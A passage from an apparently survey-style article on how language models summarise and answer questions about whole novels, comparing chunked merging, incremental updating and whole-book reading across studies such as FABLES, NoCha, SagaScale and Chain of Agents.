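I think this is the best explanation of the result, though Chang's team put more weight on the difficulty of the instructions. An updating call has to decide what to take from the chunk, what to drop from the summary and whether to reorganise it, while a merging call only has to summarise or merge. Both explanations predict that fewer updates will help. Larger chunks also let each call read much more of the book, so the Claude 2 result doesn't separate the benefit of fewer rewrites from that of more context. The updated summaries also shrank from an average of 657 tokens to 494, so they may have lost some of the detail that readers liked.

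A small test on science-fiction stories of 4,000 to 6,000 words gave a similar result. When GPT-4 read nearly all of a story in one call, its summaries scored 14.9 on ROUGE-L. When it updated a summary chunk by chunk, the score fell to 13.7 with 512-token chunks and 13.2 with 256-token chunks. The differences are small and ROUGE is a poor measure of coherence, but the team also compared the summaries of one story and judged the updated one more disjointed.

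Wan, Vig and colleagues (2024) later compared the two methods in *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization*, using GPT-4o on much shorter material, mostly groups of five articles or sections of a paper. By an automatic measure, both merging and updating gave less faithful summaries than a single plain prompt. Updating tended to lose the middle, because the model either kept its current summary, which favoured the first document, or focused on the last one.

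Miyazato, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *BookAsSumQA*, tested how well questions about 30 books could be answered from 300-token summaries. Merging scored slightly higher than updating on word overlap, 22.5 against 21.9, when GPT-4o-mini wrote the summaries, and the gap was almost identical with Llama 3.1 8B. So updating's advantage in detail did not appear when both methods were limited to 300 tokens. The evidence is thin, because the books are old enough for the models to know them already, and few of the questions are likely to concern a theme that runs through a whole book. A model generated the questions from relationships it had extracted from 1,200-character passages.

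Updating tests only one kind of representation of the whole document, a summary of about a thousand tokens that the model rewrites dozens of times, so these results don't show that such a representation is useless in general. Each rewrite can draw only on the current summary and the new chunk, so if an earlier rewrite dropped the birthday, the model cannot restore it when it reads about the piano.

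### Checking the summaries against the books

Neither the proofreaders nor GPT-4 consulted the source when they looked for errors, so a well-written summary of the sisters' novel would score highly even if it never mentioned resentment, because nothing in it would confuse a reader. Claude 2's summary of *A History of Burning*, made with 88,000-token chunks, leaves out the entire story of the family's first generation, and the team observed that this setting tended to favour the ends of books. Yet the setting's average scores were among the best in the study. Vague statements are also unlikely to lower the score. GPT-4 often wrote that a story highlights its characters' resilience and determination, which is unlikely to confuse anyone but could describe many of the novels in the set. The score also gives a misplaced comma the same weight as a failure to identify the murderer, if each makes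 one sentence confusing.

Checking whether a summary is true requires someone who knows the book. For *FABLES*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024) found 14 people who had recently read new novels for pleasure and paid them to check summaries of those books. Five models each summarised 26 books, nearly all of them fiction. GPT-4 then broke the 130 summaries into 3,158 claims, and the readers marked each one as faithful, unfaithful, partly supported or impossible to verify. They also commented on each summary as a whole.

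All the summaries came from hierarchical merging with the earlier study's prompts, but the chunk sizes differed greatly. The books averaged 121,000 tokens, so GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus often received an entire book in one call.

| Model | Chunk size (tokens) | Faithful claims | Summaries with omissions | Summaries with chronology errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 180,000 | 90.9% | 52.0% | 33.3% |
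| GPT-4 | 2,048 | 78.2% | 65.4% | 46.2% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 100,000 | 77.6% | 80.8% | 36.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2,048 | 71.5% | 84.6% | 50.0% |
| Mixtral | 2,048 | 68.7% | 65.4% | 61.5% |

The models differ as well as the chunk sizes, so these figures don't show the effect of chunk size alone. Claude 3 Opus was clearly the most faithful, but GPT-4 Turbo did no better than GPT-4, even though its chunks were about fifty times as large, and readers complained of omissions in more of its summaries. The only pattern that follows chunk size is that both models with large chunks made fewer errors in the order of events, which makes sense if a single call often contained the events in their original order.

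Kim and colleagues classified 205 of the unfaithful claims. Of these, 38.6% got the state of a character or relationship wrong, and 31.5% got an event wrong. In one summary, Roman Kitt, a character in *Divine Rivals*, is under pressure from his father to join the family business, but in the book his father bribes people to get him the job he wants. Another 11.2% got a cause wrong. In one thriller, a woman's former boyfriend becomes a murder suspect because he abused her, but the summary attributed the suspicion to how meticulous the murders were. Refuting about half of the unfaithful claims required indirect reasoning, because no sentence in the book directly contradicts them.

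Merging by fixed rules also caused errors when the last chunk of a novel contained only acknowledgements or a note about the author, which the program did not remove. A leaf call summarised this material like any other chunk, and a merge step could then treat it as part of the story. One reader complained that a summary dwelt on themes of the digital age, although the novel isn't set in the modern world. The book listed the author's social media accounts at the end. Such material affected between 19% and 35% of the summaries from every model except Claude 3 Opus. That model declined to merge the summaries for two books because the pieces did not form a logical story, which seems better than inventing one.

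Readers also noticed that some summaries gave too much weight to the ending, at least 20% of those by Claude 3 Opus and 7.7% of those by GPT-4 Turbo. Both models often received the whole book at once, so the fault more likely comes from losing information while reading very long inputs than from merging. Later tests of models given the whole book examined this problem directly.

Two of the readers found it hard to cite evidence for holistic claims about a book. One could tell at once whether a claim such as "the book grapples with the scars of colonialism" was true, but struggled to find a quotation that proved it. Another felt that the only accurate citation for a claim about style or intent would be the whole book. Kim and colleagues had a similar difficulty when they tried to automate the checking. With five retrieved passages as evidence, GPT-4 Turbo scored 24.9 out of 100 at identifying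 unfaithful claims, on a measure that combines precision and recall. With the entire book, it scored 38.6 and Claude 3 Opus scored 58.2, which was still too unreliable to replace the readers.

### Where the false claims enter

Errors in this study's original summaries could not be traced to the step that introduced them, because the researchers hadn't kept all the intermediate summaries. For *VeriTrail*, Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) made new summaries of 22 of the books and saved every output. Their system takes a claim from the final summary and looks for support in the summaries that went into it, then in the inputs to those, and so on down to the book. If the support disappears at some step, that step probably introduced the error.

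The researchers grouped the model's outputs into three stages. About 20% of the unsupported claims entered at the earliest stage, 47% at the middle stage and 32% in the final summary. Most of them therefore appeared after the model had begun working from its own earlier output, which suggests that merging introduces more unsupported claims than reading the chunks does. The percentages come from about 24 claims, which the researchers traced repeatedly with different settings, and there is no single correct way to divide a merging tree into stages. The method also traces only what is in the final summary, so it can find invented details, such as a husband, but not omitted ones, such as a birthday.

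### Giving the source back to the merge steps

Merge steps that have some of the book to check against may invent less. Ou and Lapata tried three ways of choosing the source passages for them:

- Extract: a small model, trained to pick out the sentences that best match a summary, selects them from each chunk.
- Retrieve: the chunk's summary serves as a search query, and a keyword search returns the passages of about 100 tokens that match it best.
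- Cite: the model numbers its sources as it writes the summary, and the system keeps the passages that it cited most often.

Ou and Lapata gave the merge step these passages either alongside the summaries or in place of them. The table shows the results for the larger of their two Llama models. The score combines the share of individual facts in the generated summary that an expert's summary supports with the share of individual facts in the expert's summary that the generated summary supports.

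| How the system chose passages | Novels, alongside | Novels, in place | Court documents, alongside | Court documents, in place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extract | 45.6 | 23.5 | 49.7 | 42.7 |
| Retrieve | 44.3 | 25.4 | 49.8 | 43.8 |
| Cite | 40.8 | 21.8 | 46.8 | 40.6 |
| Plain merging, no passages | 42.2 | – | 48.2 | – |

Adding well-chosen passages raised scores by two or three points on novels and by about one and a half on court documents. Choosing passages by citation gave slightly worse results than using none, and Ou and Lapata noted that the models had difficulty citing accurately. Removing the summaries lowered scores by 17 to 20 points on novels and by four to eight on court documents, compared with plain merging. A quotation from a court filing may state the point at issue, but a few lines of dialogue from a novel seldom convey what the chapter is about. Allowing more passages didn't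 make up for the missing summaries. With the smaller model, quadrupling the space for passages raised the score on novels from 23.3 to 27.9, still below the 38.4 for retrieved passages alongside summaries.

Automatic measures that compare a summary with the source gave nearly the opposite ranking. On one measure, the summaries of novels made only from cited passages scored 78.4, against 57.8 for plain merging, although they were the worst of all when compared with what experts had written. Both a summary that stays very close to the text and one that reads smoothly can miss what the book is about.

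The repair also takes more compute, because each set of passages is about as long as the summary it accompanies and so roughly doubles the input to a merge step. That may be worthwhile for a facts-based summary of a legal case, though the gain there was the smaller of the two. For a novel, the large loss when the summaries were removed suggests that the merge steps relied mainly on earlier judgments of what each chapter was about, made before the rest of the book was available.

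## Since 2023: models that read the whole book at once

If a whole novel fits in one context window, the model can assess each chapter with the rest of the book available, which removes splitting loss and merging loss. Reading loss remains, and much of the research on whole-book reading since 2023 has tried to measure it.

### Windows of a million tokens

The GPT-3 model that summarised novels in 2021 had a context window of 2,048 tokens. *One Thousand and One Pairs* (Karpinska, Thai and colleagues, 2024) lists windows of 128,000 tokens for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 200,000 for Claude 3 Opus in mid-2024. Google had already introduced a one-million-token window with Gemini 1.5 Pro early that year. *Context Rot* (Chroma, 2025) gives windows of one million tokens for GPT-4.1 and ten million for Meta's Llama 4, both released in 2025. A million tokens is enough for almost any novel. *The Count of Monte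 Cristo*, at close to half a million words, takes up about 600,000 tokens.

In *Large Language Models and Book Summarization*, Fu, Conde and colleagues (2026) describe divide-and-conquer summarising as necessary because context windows were narrow. If that were the only reason for chunking, it should have become pointless once whole books fitted in the window.

A model can have the whole book in its window and still make little use of most of it. To produce each token, the model computes weights over the tokens in its window and draws on each token in proportion to its weight, a process called attention. Within one such computation the weights add up to one, so a sentence about a forgotten birthday shares that total with more than a hundred thousand other tokens. The model can still give that sentence a large weight when it gets to the sale of the piano, but whether it does depends on what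 it learned in training.

### Finding one fact and combining many

*Lost in the Middle*, a 2023 paper by Nelson Liu and six colleagues, found that models relied too much on the beginning and end of their input and neglected the material in between. The effect is now known by the paper's title. For simple lookups, it seems to have mostly disappeared. Chroma hid a sentence at 11 positions in long texts and found no notable difference in how well 2025 models retrieved it.

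Performance still fell as inputs grew longer in Chroma's experiments on 18 models, a decline Chroma calls context rot. Its test is a version of the "needle in a haystack", in which a model has to answer a question from one sentence buried in a long text. One question asked for the best writing advice the author had received from a college classmate, and the hidden sentence said it was to write every week. Chroma kept the question and the sentence fixed and changed only the amount of unrelated text, so only length could explain a decline. The decline was steeper when the hidden sentence was less similar in meaning to the question. Adding one similar but wrong sentence, such as a tip from a college professor, also lowered scores, and adding four lowered them further. Chroma works on retrieval software, which is worth more if long inputs are unreliable, but it published the code for its tests.

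The *NoLiMa* benchmark removes the shared wording between question and answer. A typical question asks which character has been to Helsinki, when the text says only that Yuki lives next to the Kiasma museum. Thirteen models did well on short texts and substantially worse on long ones.

In all these tests, the model has to find one sentence. To answer a holistic question, it has to find several and recognize that they belong together. The question of why a woman sold a piano shares no words with the passage about a forgotten birthday, and a long novel probably contains other birthdays and quarrels. Good needle scores are therefore weak evidence that a model can answer holistic questions about novels. GPT-4 Turbo scored 100% on the basic needle test at 128,000 tokens, but 40.2% on the benchmark that Karpinska and colleagues built from real books.

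### NoCha: two claims at a time

That benchmark is called NoCha, short for "a novel challenge". Twenty-three readers wrote 1,001 pairs of claims about 67 books they had read, nearly all of them novels. The books average 127,000 tokens, and 63 of them came out in 2023 or 2024, so the models are unlikely to have seen them in training. Each pair has a true claim and a false claim about the same event or character. The model receives the entire book and one claim, explains its reasoning, and answers true or false. It gets credit only if it judges both claims in a pair correctly.

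An example on NoCha's project page comes from *The Tainted Cup*. The true claim is that Nusis, despite her skills, cannot work out what type of portal a certain key opens, and the false claim is that she can. The "key" is actually a cure for a poison, so there is no portal to identify. Both claims mention that the key came from a wooden chest. One model rejected the true claim on the grounds that the key had not been in the chest, but accepted that detail when it judged the false claim. If the claims were scored separately, the model's answer to the false claim would have earned credit for an understanding it didn't have.

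The results for the models available only through their makers' services were as follows.

| Model | Both claims right | True claims right | False claims right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 55.8% | 77.5% | 75.9% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 49.4% | 82.2% | 64.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 48.1% | 59.7% | 83.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 41.0% | 55.3% | 83.5% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 40.2% | 57.2% | 78.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 34.2% | 51.7% | 78.1% |
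| Random guessing | 25.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |

All the models with downloadable weights scored below random guessing. The models attempted different sets of books, because some books were too long for some context windows and the Gemini models refused about half of the cases. On the 354 pairs that all six had in common, the models ranked in nearly the same order.

GPT-4o's results show why the pairs matter. It attempted 617 pairs and failed 273. In 258 of those failures it gave both claims the same verdict, although they contradict each other, and it got both wrong in the other 15. So when GPT-4o missed the relevant fact, it usually called both claims true or both false, and still got one of them right. Its accuracy per claim, about 77%, therefore makes its reading look much better than it was.

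New readers of six of the books agreed with 148 of 152 labels, or 97.4%, but that is a rate per claim, not per pair. If the 152 claims made up 76 complete pairs, the four mistakes could affect at most four pairs, so people would have got at least about 95% of pairs right. Either way, people outscored GPT-4o by roughly 20 points per claim and 40 per pair.

For 121 of the pairs, readers also marked how much of the book was needed to check them. One or two sentences were enough for 12.4%, a longer passage for 39.7%, and 47.9% required reasoning over the whole book. On average, the six models judged 59.8% of the sentence-level pairs correctly, 47.6% of the passage-level pairs and 41.6% of the whole-book pairs. Accuracy drops as one would expect, but the size of the gap is uncertain because only about 15 pairs were at sentence level.

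One of the failures shows what a whole-book claim involves. In Kristen Perrin's *How to Solve Your Own Murder*, a young woman, Emily, is pregnant in 1966, and either of two men could be the father. Her baby grows up and has a daughter, Annie. Near the end of the book, in the present day, one of the men, John, tells Annie that he is her grandfather, which means he was the father of Emily's child. Gemini 1.5 Pro had all this evidence in its context window but rejected the claim that John was the father because the text never states it explicitly.

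Karpinska and colleagues also tested GPT-4o with only parts of each book, using a keyword search to rank excerpts of about 285 words by how well they matched the claim. GPT-4o got 28.2% of pairs right with the top 5 excerpts, 44.1% with 25, and 49.7% with 50. On the pairs that all the models could attempt, it got 51.0% with 50 excerpts and 58.2% with the full book. Fifty excerpts made up only 17% of a book on average, so GPT-4o gained about seven points from reading the rest. With 50 excerpts, it got 73.3% of sentence-level pairs right but only 41.4% of whole-book pairs. The excerpts were also arranged by relevance rather than in story order, which probably made plots harder to follow.

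The study's most direct measurement of reading loss comes from four short-story collections. The models judged the same claims twice, once with only the relevant story in the window and once with the entire collection, about 129,000 tokens. Adding the irrelevant stories lowered Claude 3 Opus's score by as much as 44.5 points. GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had smaller but still substantial losses, and the Gemini models were fairly stable. Splitting the book would therefore have helped some of these models, provided that someone knew where to split it.

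The models sometimes gave faulty reasons for correct verdicts. Three of the researchers checked explanations for books they had read, and found mistakes in 16.9% of Claude 3 Opus's explanations for correct verdicts and 21.7% of GPT-4o's. Accuracy also varied with setting, and the six models together judged 56.4% of pairs correctly for historical fiction, 46.8% for contemporary fiction and 38.8% for speculative fiction. A model can draw on what it already knows about a real place like Victorian London, but it has to get the rules of an invented world from the book.

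### Newer scores

*CLIPPER* (Pham, Chang and Iyyer, 2025) reports that the best NoCha score as of February 2025 was 67.4%, from OpenAI's o1-preview. If people get 95% of pairs right, the gap between GPT-4o and human readers shrank by about three-tenths in under a year, to nearly 30 points. That figure is probably out of date, because o1-preview dates from September 2024 and several generations of models have followed it.

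Scores on other tests of fiction rose quickly during 2025. The questions in Fiction.LiveBench are meant to require real understanding of a long story. At 128,000 tokens, o3 scored 100% and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 90.6%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 achieves near-perfect performance on long context benchmark*. A perfect score mostly means that the test has become too easy at that length. In another article, The Decoder reports that o3's accuracy declined on longer texts, while Gemini 2.5 Pro was more stable.

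Du, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SagaScale*, used longer books and harder questions. They tested 12 models on 1,124 questions about 103 novels, with the English ones averaging more than 250,000 tokens. A model wrote the questions from Wikipedia or Baidu Baike plot descriptions together with matching passages of the book, and the team threw out every question that any of four strong models could answer without the book. They then compared three ways of answering:

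- The model reads the whole novel.
- One search returns three passages of 512 tokens each.
- The model searches repeatedly, up to eight times, and decides when it has enough.

When the novel fitted in the window, reading all of it beat the single search by 10.9 points on average and the repeated search by 4.4. GPT-4.1 and the Gemini 2.5 models, which have million-token windows, all scored higher with the whole book than any model did with repeated search, where the best score was 64.8%. Most of the other models still struggled with texts of this length, and Du and colleagues single out Gemini 2.5 Pro as the exception.

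Eight searches return at most about 12,000 tokens, less than 5% of an average English novel in the set, yet repeated search comes within 4.4 points of reading the whole book. Many of the questions must therefore depend on a few passages that a good search can find. SagaScale is strong evidence that the best models can use a very long input, but weaker evidence about how they handle themes that run through a whole book, because it includes only questions with short, checkable answers.

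### What whole-book summaries emphasise

Summaries are closer to the original problem, since nobody tells the model what to look for. Fu and colleagues tested whether giving a model the text of a famous book improves its summary. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each wrote ten summaries of each of 25 classics, five from memory and five from the full text with an instruction to ignore prior knowledge. The same two models then judged the summaries, comparing each one from memory with each one from the text, for 25 comparisons per book. Scores range from −25, if the judge found the summary from the text more complete every time, to +25, if it found the one from memory more complete every time.

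Reading usually helped. The average scores were negative for every combination of writer and judge, and for most books many of the scores were below −20. But memory did better in many of the comparisons for four works. With Gemini as the writer, *The Divine Comedy* and *Hamlet* scored between 19 and 25. *Ulysses* had positive scores in most settings, and *The Count of Monte Cristo* scored above 20 in some.

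Fu and colleagues suggest that the model misses information in the middle of a very long book such as *Monte Cristo*. That can't explain the result for *Hamlet*, which is short. They also found that some of Gemini's summaries of *The Divine Comedy* were incomplete. Gemini tended to go through a text chapter by chapter, and that poem has many chapters. So even with the whole work in its context window, the model produced something like a series of leaf summaries, and sometimes didn't reach the end. The judges compared only completeness and did not have the books, so a summary from memory could also have won by including events that never happened. However, a manual check of some summaries broadly agreed with the judges.

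Hicke, Hamilton and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Flows*, studied which parts of a story a summary covers. They collected Wikipedia's plot summaries of 150 out-of-copyright novels and had nine models summarise the same books. Each model summarised each book four times, working from either the full text or only the title and author, with and without Wikipedia's advice on plot summaries. Another model then matched each sentence in these 5,400 summaries and in Wikipedia's to the chapters it described. On four novels that two experts had matched by hand, this model scored about 80 out of 100 on a measure that combines precision and recall.

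The table below shows some of the results. Position runs from 0 at the start of the book to 1 at the end, and each row for a single model shows the average over all four prompts.

| Summaries | Chapters that no sentence describes | Average position of the chapters described |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 22% | 0.54 |
| GPT 5.4 | 17% | 0.57 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24% | 0.57 |
| Qwen 3.5 (9 billion parameters) | 45% | 0.54 |
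| All models, full text | 27% | 0.57 |
| All models, title and author only | 42% | 0.53 |

The strongest models skipped about as many chapters as people did, so by this crude measure the common 2024 complaint that summaries omit large parts of the book no longer applies to them. They put more weight on the ending than people did. The average position of the material they covered was only about one chapter later in a book of 32, but this shift came largely from a late spike in coverage, which human summaries lack.

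Readers of the 2024 summaries had also complained about a bias toward endings, but it wasn't clear whether merging or reading had caused it. The summaries here showed the same bias without any merging. The bias was also stronger when the models had the text in front of them, while summaries from memory were close to the human balance. If the models gave endings more weight in general, the bias should appear in both conditions, so the likelier cause is how they use a very long input. This comparison calls for some caution because the summaries from memory were shorter and nearly a quarter of their sentences matched no chapter.

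Hicke and colleagues also measured attention in one small model, Qwen 3.5 with 9 billion parameters, as it summarised four novels. For each sentence of the summary, they measured how much attention went to each chapter. In 63% of cases, the chapter with the most attention was one that the sentence described. For *Carmilla*, with 17 chapters, the figure was 86% or 95%, depending on the prompt. For *Rookwood*, with 51 chapters, it was 25% or 33%. This difference could reflect reading loss, but four books and one small model are not enough to establish that, and *Kim*, with only 15 chapters, had a lower figure than *Kazan*, with 27.

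Coverage is also a limited measure of understanding, because a summary of the sisters' novel could match all the right chapters and still present their events as unrelated.

### Finding errors in a summary

*LongNovel* (2026) reverses the task. The model receives a stretch of consecutive chapters and a summary of 900 to 1,500 words, and has to decide whether the summary contains errors. The test set has 600 summaries in Chinese and English, half of them with errors, and the chapter stretches come in four lengths from 16,000 to 100,000 tokens. Models made some of the errors when summarising. The team created others by having models alter human-written summaries, for example by changing a name, reversing a cause or inventing an event. Random guessing would score about 50% in the table.

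| Model | 16,000 tokens | 32,000 | 64,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 78.5% | 81.0% | 83.0% | 83.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 78.5% | 77.0% | 81.0% | 74.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.5% | 66.5% | 68.0% | 67.0% |
| DeepSeek-v3 | 75.5% | 73.5% | 68.0% | 67.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 56.8% | 60.8% | 53.3% | 48.0% |
| Qwen3-8B after training on the task | 77.3% | 77.0% | 80.0% | 76.0% |

Most of the untrained models got worse as inputs got longer, but DeepSeek-v4-flash did not. Its scores at the two longest settings are based on 100 summaries each and are uncertain by seven or eight points either way, so it may not have improved either. Still, long inputs evidently do not always cause context rot.

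The last row supports the same conclusion. Qwen3-8B was trained only on examples of about 16,000 and 32,000 tokens, but it also improved at 100,000. Some of this gain may come from learning to recognize artificially inserted errors. But when the team trained it only on errors that models had made naturally, the score at 100,000 tokens still rose from 48% to 71%.

*LongNovel* also compares reading the whole text with working in pieces. A program cut the summary into short segments, found the matching part of the novel for each, and had the model check them one at a time. The summary passed only if every segment passed. GPT-5.2 scored 83% this way at 64,000 tokens and 75% at 100,000, slightly above its whole-text scores, though the differences were well within the margin of error. DeepSeek-v3 fell to roughly chance. Requiring every segment to pass explains much of the difference between the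 models. Even if a model wrongly rejects a correct segment only 2% of the time, a faithful summary of 20 segments still fails about one time in three, so splitting the task works only for models that make few mistakes on individual segments.

The newest models in these studies, such as GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, are older than the strongest ones of December 2026, so their scores are best taken as a lower limit on what models can now achieve when reading a whole book. Even these scores show that a model's comprehension does not have to collapse before a text reaches 100,000 tokens.

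### Reading whole against merging

The clearest test of how much splitting a book harms the summary would have one model summarise the same new novels both in a single pass and by merging summaries of their parts, with people who know the books judging the results. None of these studies did this. Wan and colleagues used much shorter material, the Claude 2 result on chunk size relied on a score calculated without reference to the source text, and Kim and colleagues varied the model along with the chunk size. SagaScale compared whole-book reading with search, in which most of the book never enters the context window.

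Dividing the book worked better in an experiment by Pham and colleagues, who had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write true and false claims about novels to use as training data. In one method, the model received the whole book, about 90,000 tokens on average. In the other, it outlined each chapter separately and then wrote claims from the outlines, with a short summary of the entire book as background for claims about a single chapter. A check by hand found no errors in 26.9% of the claims from the whole text and 83.3% of the claims from the outlines.

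The outlines mainly helped Claude keep track of where things happened, and most of that difference has little to do with understanding the story. Working from the whole text, Claude cited the wrong chapters for 28.9% of its claims, against 4.6% with outlines. It also repeated more claims and was more likely to reveal where the evidence was. The share of invalid claims was nearly the same, at 11.5% of 52 claims from the whole text and 9.1% of 66 with outlines.

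The outlines also left things out. A small Llama model trained on the outline-based claims improved from 27.9% to 76.0% on new claims of the same kind, but only from 16.5% to 32.2% on NoCha. Pham and colleagues think this is because human readers ask about details that the outlines often lack, which is a form of splitting loss in the training data. The method was only partly divided, since GPT-4o wrote the background summary with the whole book in its context window.

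## 2024–2025: when splitting a document beats reading it whole

Splitting a document breaks connections between its parts, but a model reading it whole makes more errors as the length grows. Which method loses more depends on the text, the model and the question. In 2024, two research teams built systems that split long documents and compared them with models reading the same documents in a single pass. In 2025, Xu and colleagues expressed the trade-off as a formula and tested it on six tasks. Most tasks in these studies come with a question, so the model reading each part can search for relevant information from the start. This makes them easier to split than a request to summarise a novel.

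### Passing a message along the chunks

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Agents*, arranged the calls as a relay:

1. A program cuts the document into chunks small enough for a window of 8,000 tokens.
2. The first worker receives the first chunk and the question, and writes a message with any evidence that might help.
3. Each later worker receives its own chunk, the question and the previous message, and writes a new message covering both.
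4. A separate call, the manager, receives the question and the last message, and writes the answer.

This method is incremental updating in which the workers are also given a question. For one test question, the workers and manager had to identify the celestial body that was the main destination of space missions Gary L. Bennett worked on. The first worker's message listed Voyager, Galileo and Ulysses among his missions. The third worker added that Ulysses explored the polar regions of the Sun, and the manager answered "Sun". A worker with only a passage about Ulysses would have had no reason to connect it with Bennett. A system that instead searched for relevant passages answered "Mars".

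The relay beat single-pass reading in every comparison. Claude 3 Opus, Anthropic's strongest model in early 2024, scored 6.6 out of 100 on NarrativeQA's questions about books and film scripts when it read as much of the text as fitted in its 200,000-token window. As a relay with 8,000-token windows, it scored 24.0. On NarrativeQA, the relay's lead was just as large for texts that fitted completely in the 200,000-token window. On summaries of whole books, the model scored 14.0 in a single pass and 17.5 as a relay.

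These figures probably exaggerate the harm done by long inputs. The NarrativeQA score measures word overlap with a short reference answer, so a correct but wordy answer scores badly. Opus scored only 5.9 even when a search step gave it 8,000 tokens of selected passages, while an older Google model, PaLM 2, scored 19.1 with the same kind of help. Something other than length, perhaps the style of its answers, must have lowered Opus's score.

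Other gains came with hardly any splitting. On Qasper, a set of questions about research papers, Google's Gemini Ultra scored 21.7 with a 32,000-token window and 35.1 when run as a relay. But the average paper needed only 1.12 workers, so usually one worker read the whole paper and passed notes to the manager. Writing down the evidence before answering seems to have helped whether or not the text was split.

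Comparing ways of splitting is more informative. On NarrativeQA, the relay scored 25.3 with a PaLM 2 model. The score fell to 17.0 when the workers took notes independently and sent them straight to the manager, and to 11.3 when each worker answered alone and the majority answer was used. The last result is unsurprising if most workers had no relevant passage.

The relay's weakness is that its result depends on the order of the chunks. Reading from the last chunk to the first lowered the NarrativeQA score to 21.6. Zhang and colleagues also ran the relay five times on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles, and scored only the best of the five answers to each question, chosen by comparison with the correct one. Five runs in the normal order scored 67.1 and five in random orders scored 75.7, so the relay evidently found some answers in one order that it missed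 in another.

Gupta, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Chow-Liu Ordering for Long-Context Reasoning in Chain-of-Agents*, tried to choose a better order for the chunks. Their program measures how similar the chunks are in meaning and links the most similar ones in a tree. It starts from the chunk closest to the question and works outwards, so related chunks reach the relay close together. On multiple-choice questions about books, this raised GPT-4.1's score from 82.8% to 85.1% and that of the much smaller Qwen-3 14B from 24.9% to 30.3%.

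*PARSER* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) ran a controlled test of how order matters, placing the same evidence in documents of 894,000 tokens either in the order the reasoning required or in reverse. A question might ask which of two films had the director who died first. If a director's date of death comes before the passage linking him to the film, a relay worker has no reason to keep the date. Two relay readers, both specially trained for such questions, did much worse on the reversed documents.

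### Structured reports with confidence ratings

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024), in *LLM×MapReduce*, kept the workers independent and changed what they return. They wanted to handle two problems: evidence in one chunk may make sense only alongside evidence in another (dependence), and chunks may support contradictory answers (conflict). In the map stage, each worker therefore returns a report with four parts:

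- the facts in its chunk that bear on the question;
- the reasoning from those facts to an answer;
- the answer itself, or "no information", in which case the system ignores the report;
- a confidence rating out of 5.

If the reports are too long for one call, a collapse stage merges groups of them into reports of the same form, repeating until they fit. A final reduce call then writes the answer. The reports include facts and reasoning to help with dependence, and ratings to help with conflict.

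Ratings from separate calls are useful only if a 4 means the same thing in each, so every worker receives the same worked examples. In one example, the text says that Jerry is 18, can swim and wants to be an athlete. The claim that he can swim gets 5 points, the claim that he will become an athlete gets 3.5, and the claim that he can play chess gets 0.

On InfiniteBench, a set of tasks with inputs averaging more than 100,000 tokens, Llama 3 70B averaged 68.7 with this method, despite having a context window of only 8,000 tokens. Reading in a single pass, GPT-4 averaged 57.3 and Claude 2, a 2023 model, averaged 51.6. The test that compares both approaches on the same model uses Qwen2-72B, a 2024 Alibaba model with a 128,000-token context window.

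| Task | Qwen2-72B, single pass | Qwen2-72B, split |
|---|---|---|
| Find the value stored under a key | 29.0 | 98.8 |
| Name a masked character | 23.0 | 46.5 |
| Find a bug in code | 45.4 | 54.8 |
| Multiple-choice questions | 81.7 | 83.8 |
| Open questions | 22.0 | 23.1 |
| Summaries | 31.9 | 32.4 |
| Find a number in a list | 59.7 | 54.3 |
| Average, with two easier search tasks | 54.7 | 66.0 |

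Looking up a value accounts for about 70% of the total gain from splitting. On ordinary questions and summaries, splitting gained at most about two points, so the average overstates how broadly the method helped this model.

The structure of the reports mattered more than the confidence ratings. With Llama 3, removing the calibration of the ratings lowered the average score on the English tasks from 41.2 to 39.2, and removing the report structure as well lowered it to 25.9. When workers return only their answers, the final call has little information for resolving disagreements or combining partial evidence.

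Zhou and colleagues also ran Chain of Agents with Llama 3, and it averaged only 16.0. It found a passkey hidden in the text 9.3% of the time, compared with 100% for their own system. They attribute the low scores to its having no way to resolve conflicts. Zhang and colleagues, however, had found that a relay beats parallel workers. Each team built its own version of the rival method, and such systems depend heavily on their prompts, so neither result shows which arrangement is better.

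A worker's report can't include evidence that the worker doesn't recognise. If the question is why the woman in the sisters' novel sells the piano, the worker whose section mentions the forgotten birthday could reasonably return "no information", and the system would drop its report.

### The three losses as a formula

Xu and colleagues start from a score S, scaled so that it is above 0 and at most 1. The fidelity of a system is the score of its actual answer divided by the score of the right answer. They write this as the product of three ratios, each corresponding to one kind of loss:

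- The splitting ratio is the score that the best available merge step could get from perfect chunk outputs of the permitted form, divided by the score of the right answer.
- The merging ratio is the score that the actual merge step would get from those perfect outputs, divided by the score that the best merge step would get from them.
- The reading ratio is the score that the actual merge step gets from the workers' real outputs, divided by the score it would get from perfect ones.

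When the ratios are multiplied, the intermediate scores cancel and only the actual answer's score over the right answer's remains. If the loss L is defined as −log of a ratio, the product becomes a sum:

fidelity = splitting ratio × merging ratio × reading ratio

L(system) = L(splitting) + L(merging) + L(reading)

In a made-up example, the splitting ratio is 0.9, the merging ratio 0.95 and the reading ratio 0.9. The fidelity is then 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.9 ≈ 0.77, compared with 0.70 for a single reader. In natural logarithms, the losses are 0.105, 0.051 and 0.105, for a total of 0.26, compared with 0.36 for the single reader. If the answer depends more on links between chunks, so that the splitting ratio is 0.5, the fidelity falls to 0.43. Better workers and a better merge step could raise it to 0.5 at most, which is still below the single reader's 0.70.

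The formula is true by definition, so experiments can't confirm or refute it, but it shows which repairs could help. Measuring the ratios requires perfect chunk outputs. A program can compute these for a list of numbers, but nobody knows what a perfect set of chunk summaries would contain for a novel. Xu and colleagues therefore infer the losses from how scores change with chunk size.

The splitting ratio also depends on what the workers may return, not only on the task. When the task is to find the second smallest number, asking each worker for its two smallest numbers instead of its second smallest changes the ratio. If workers could return their whole chunks, there would be no splitting loss, but the merge step would have to read the entire text.

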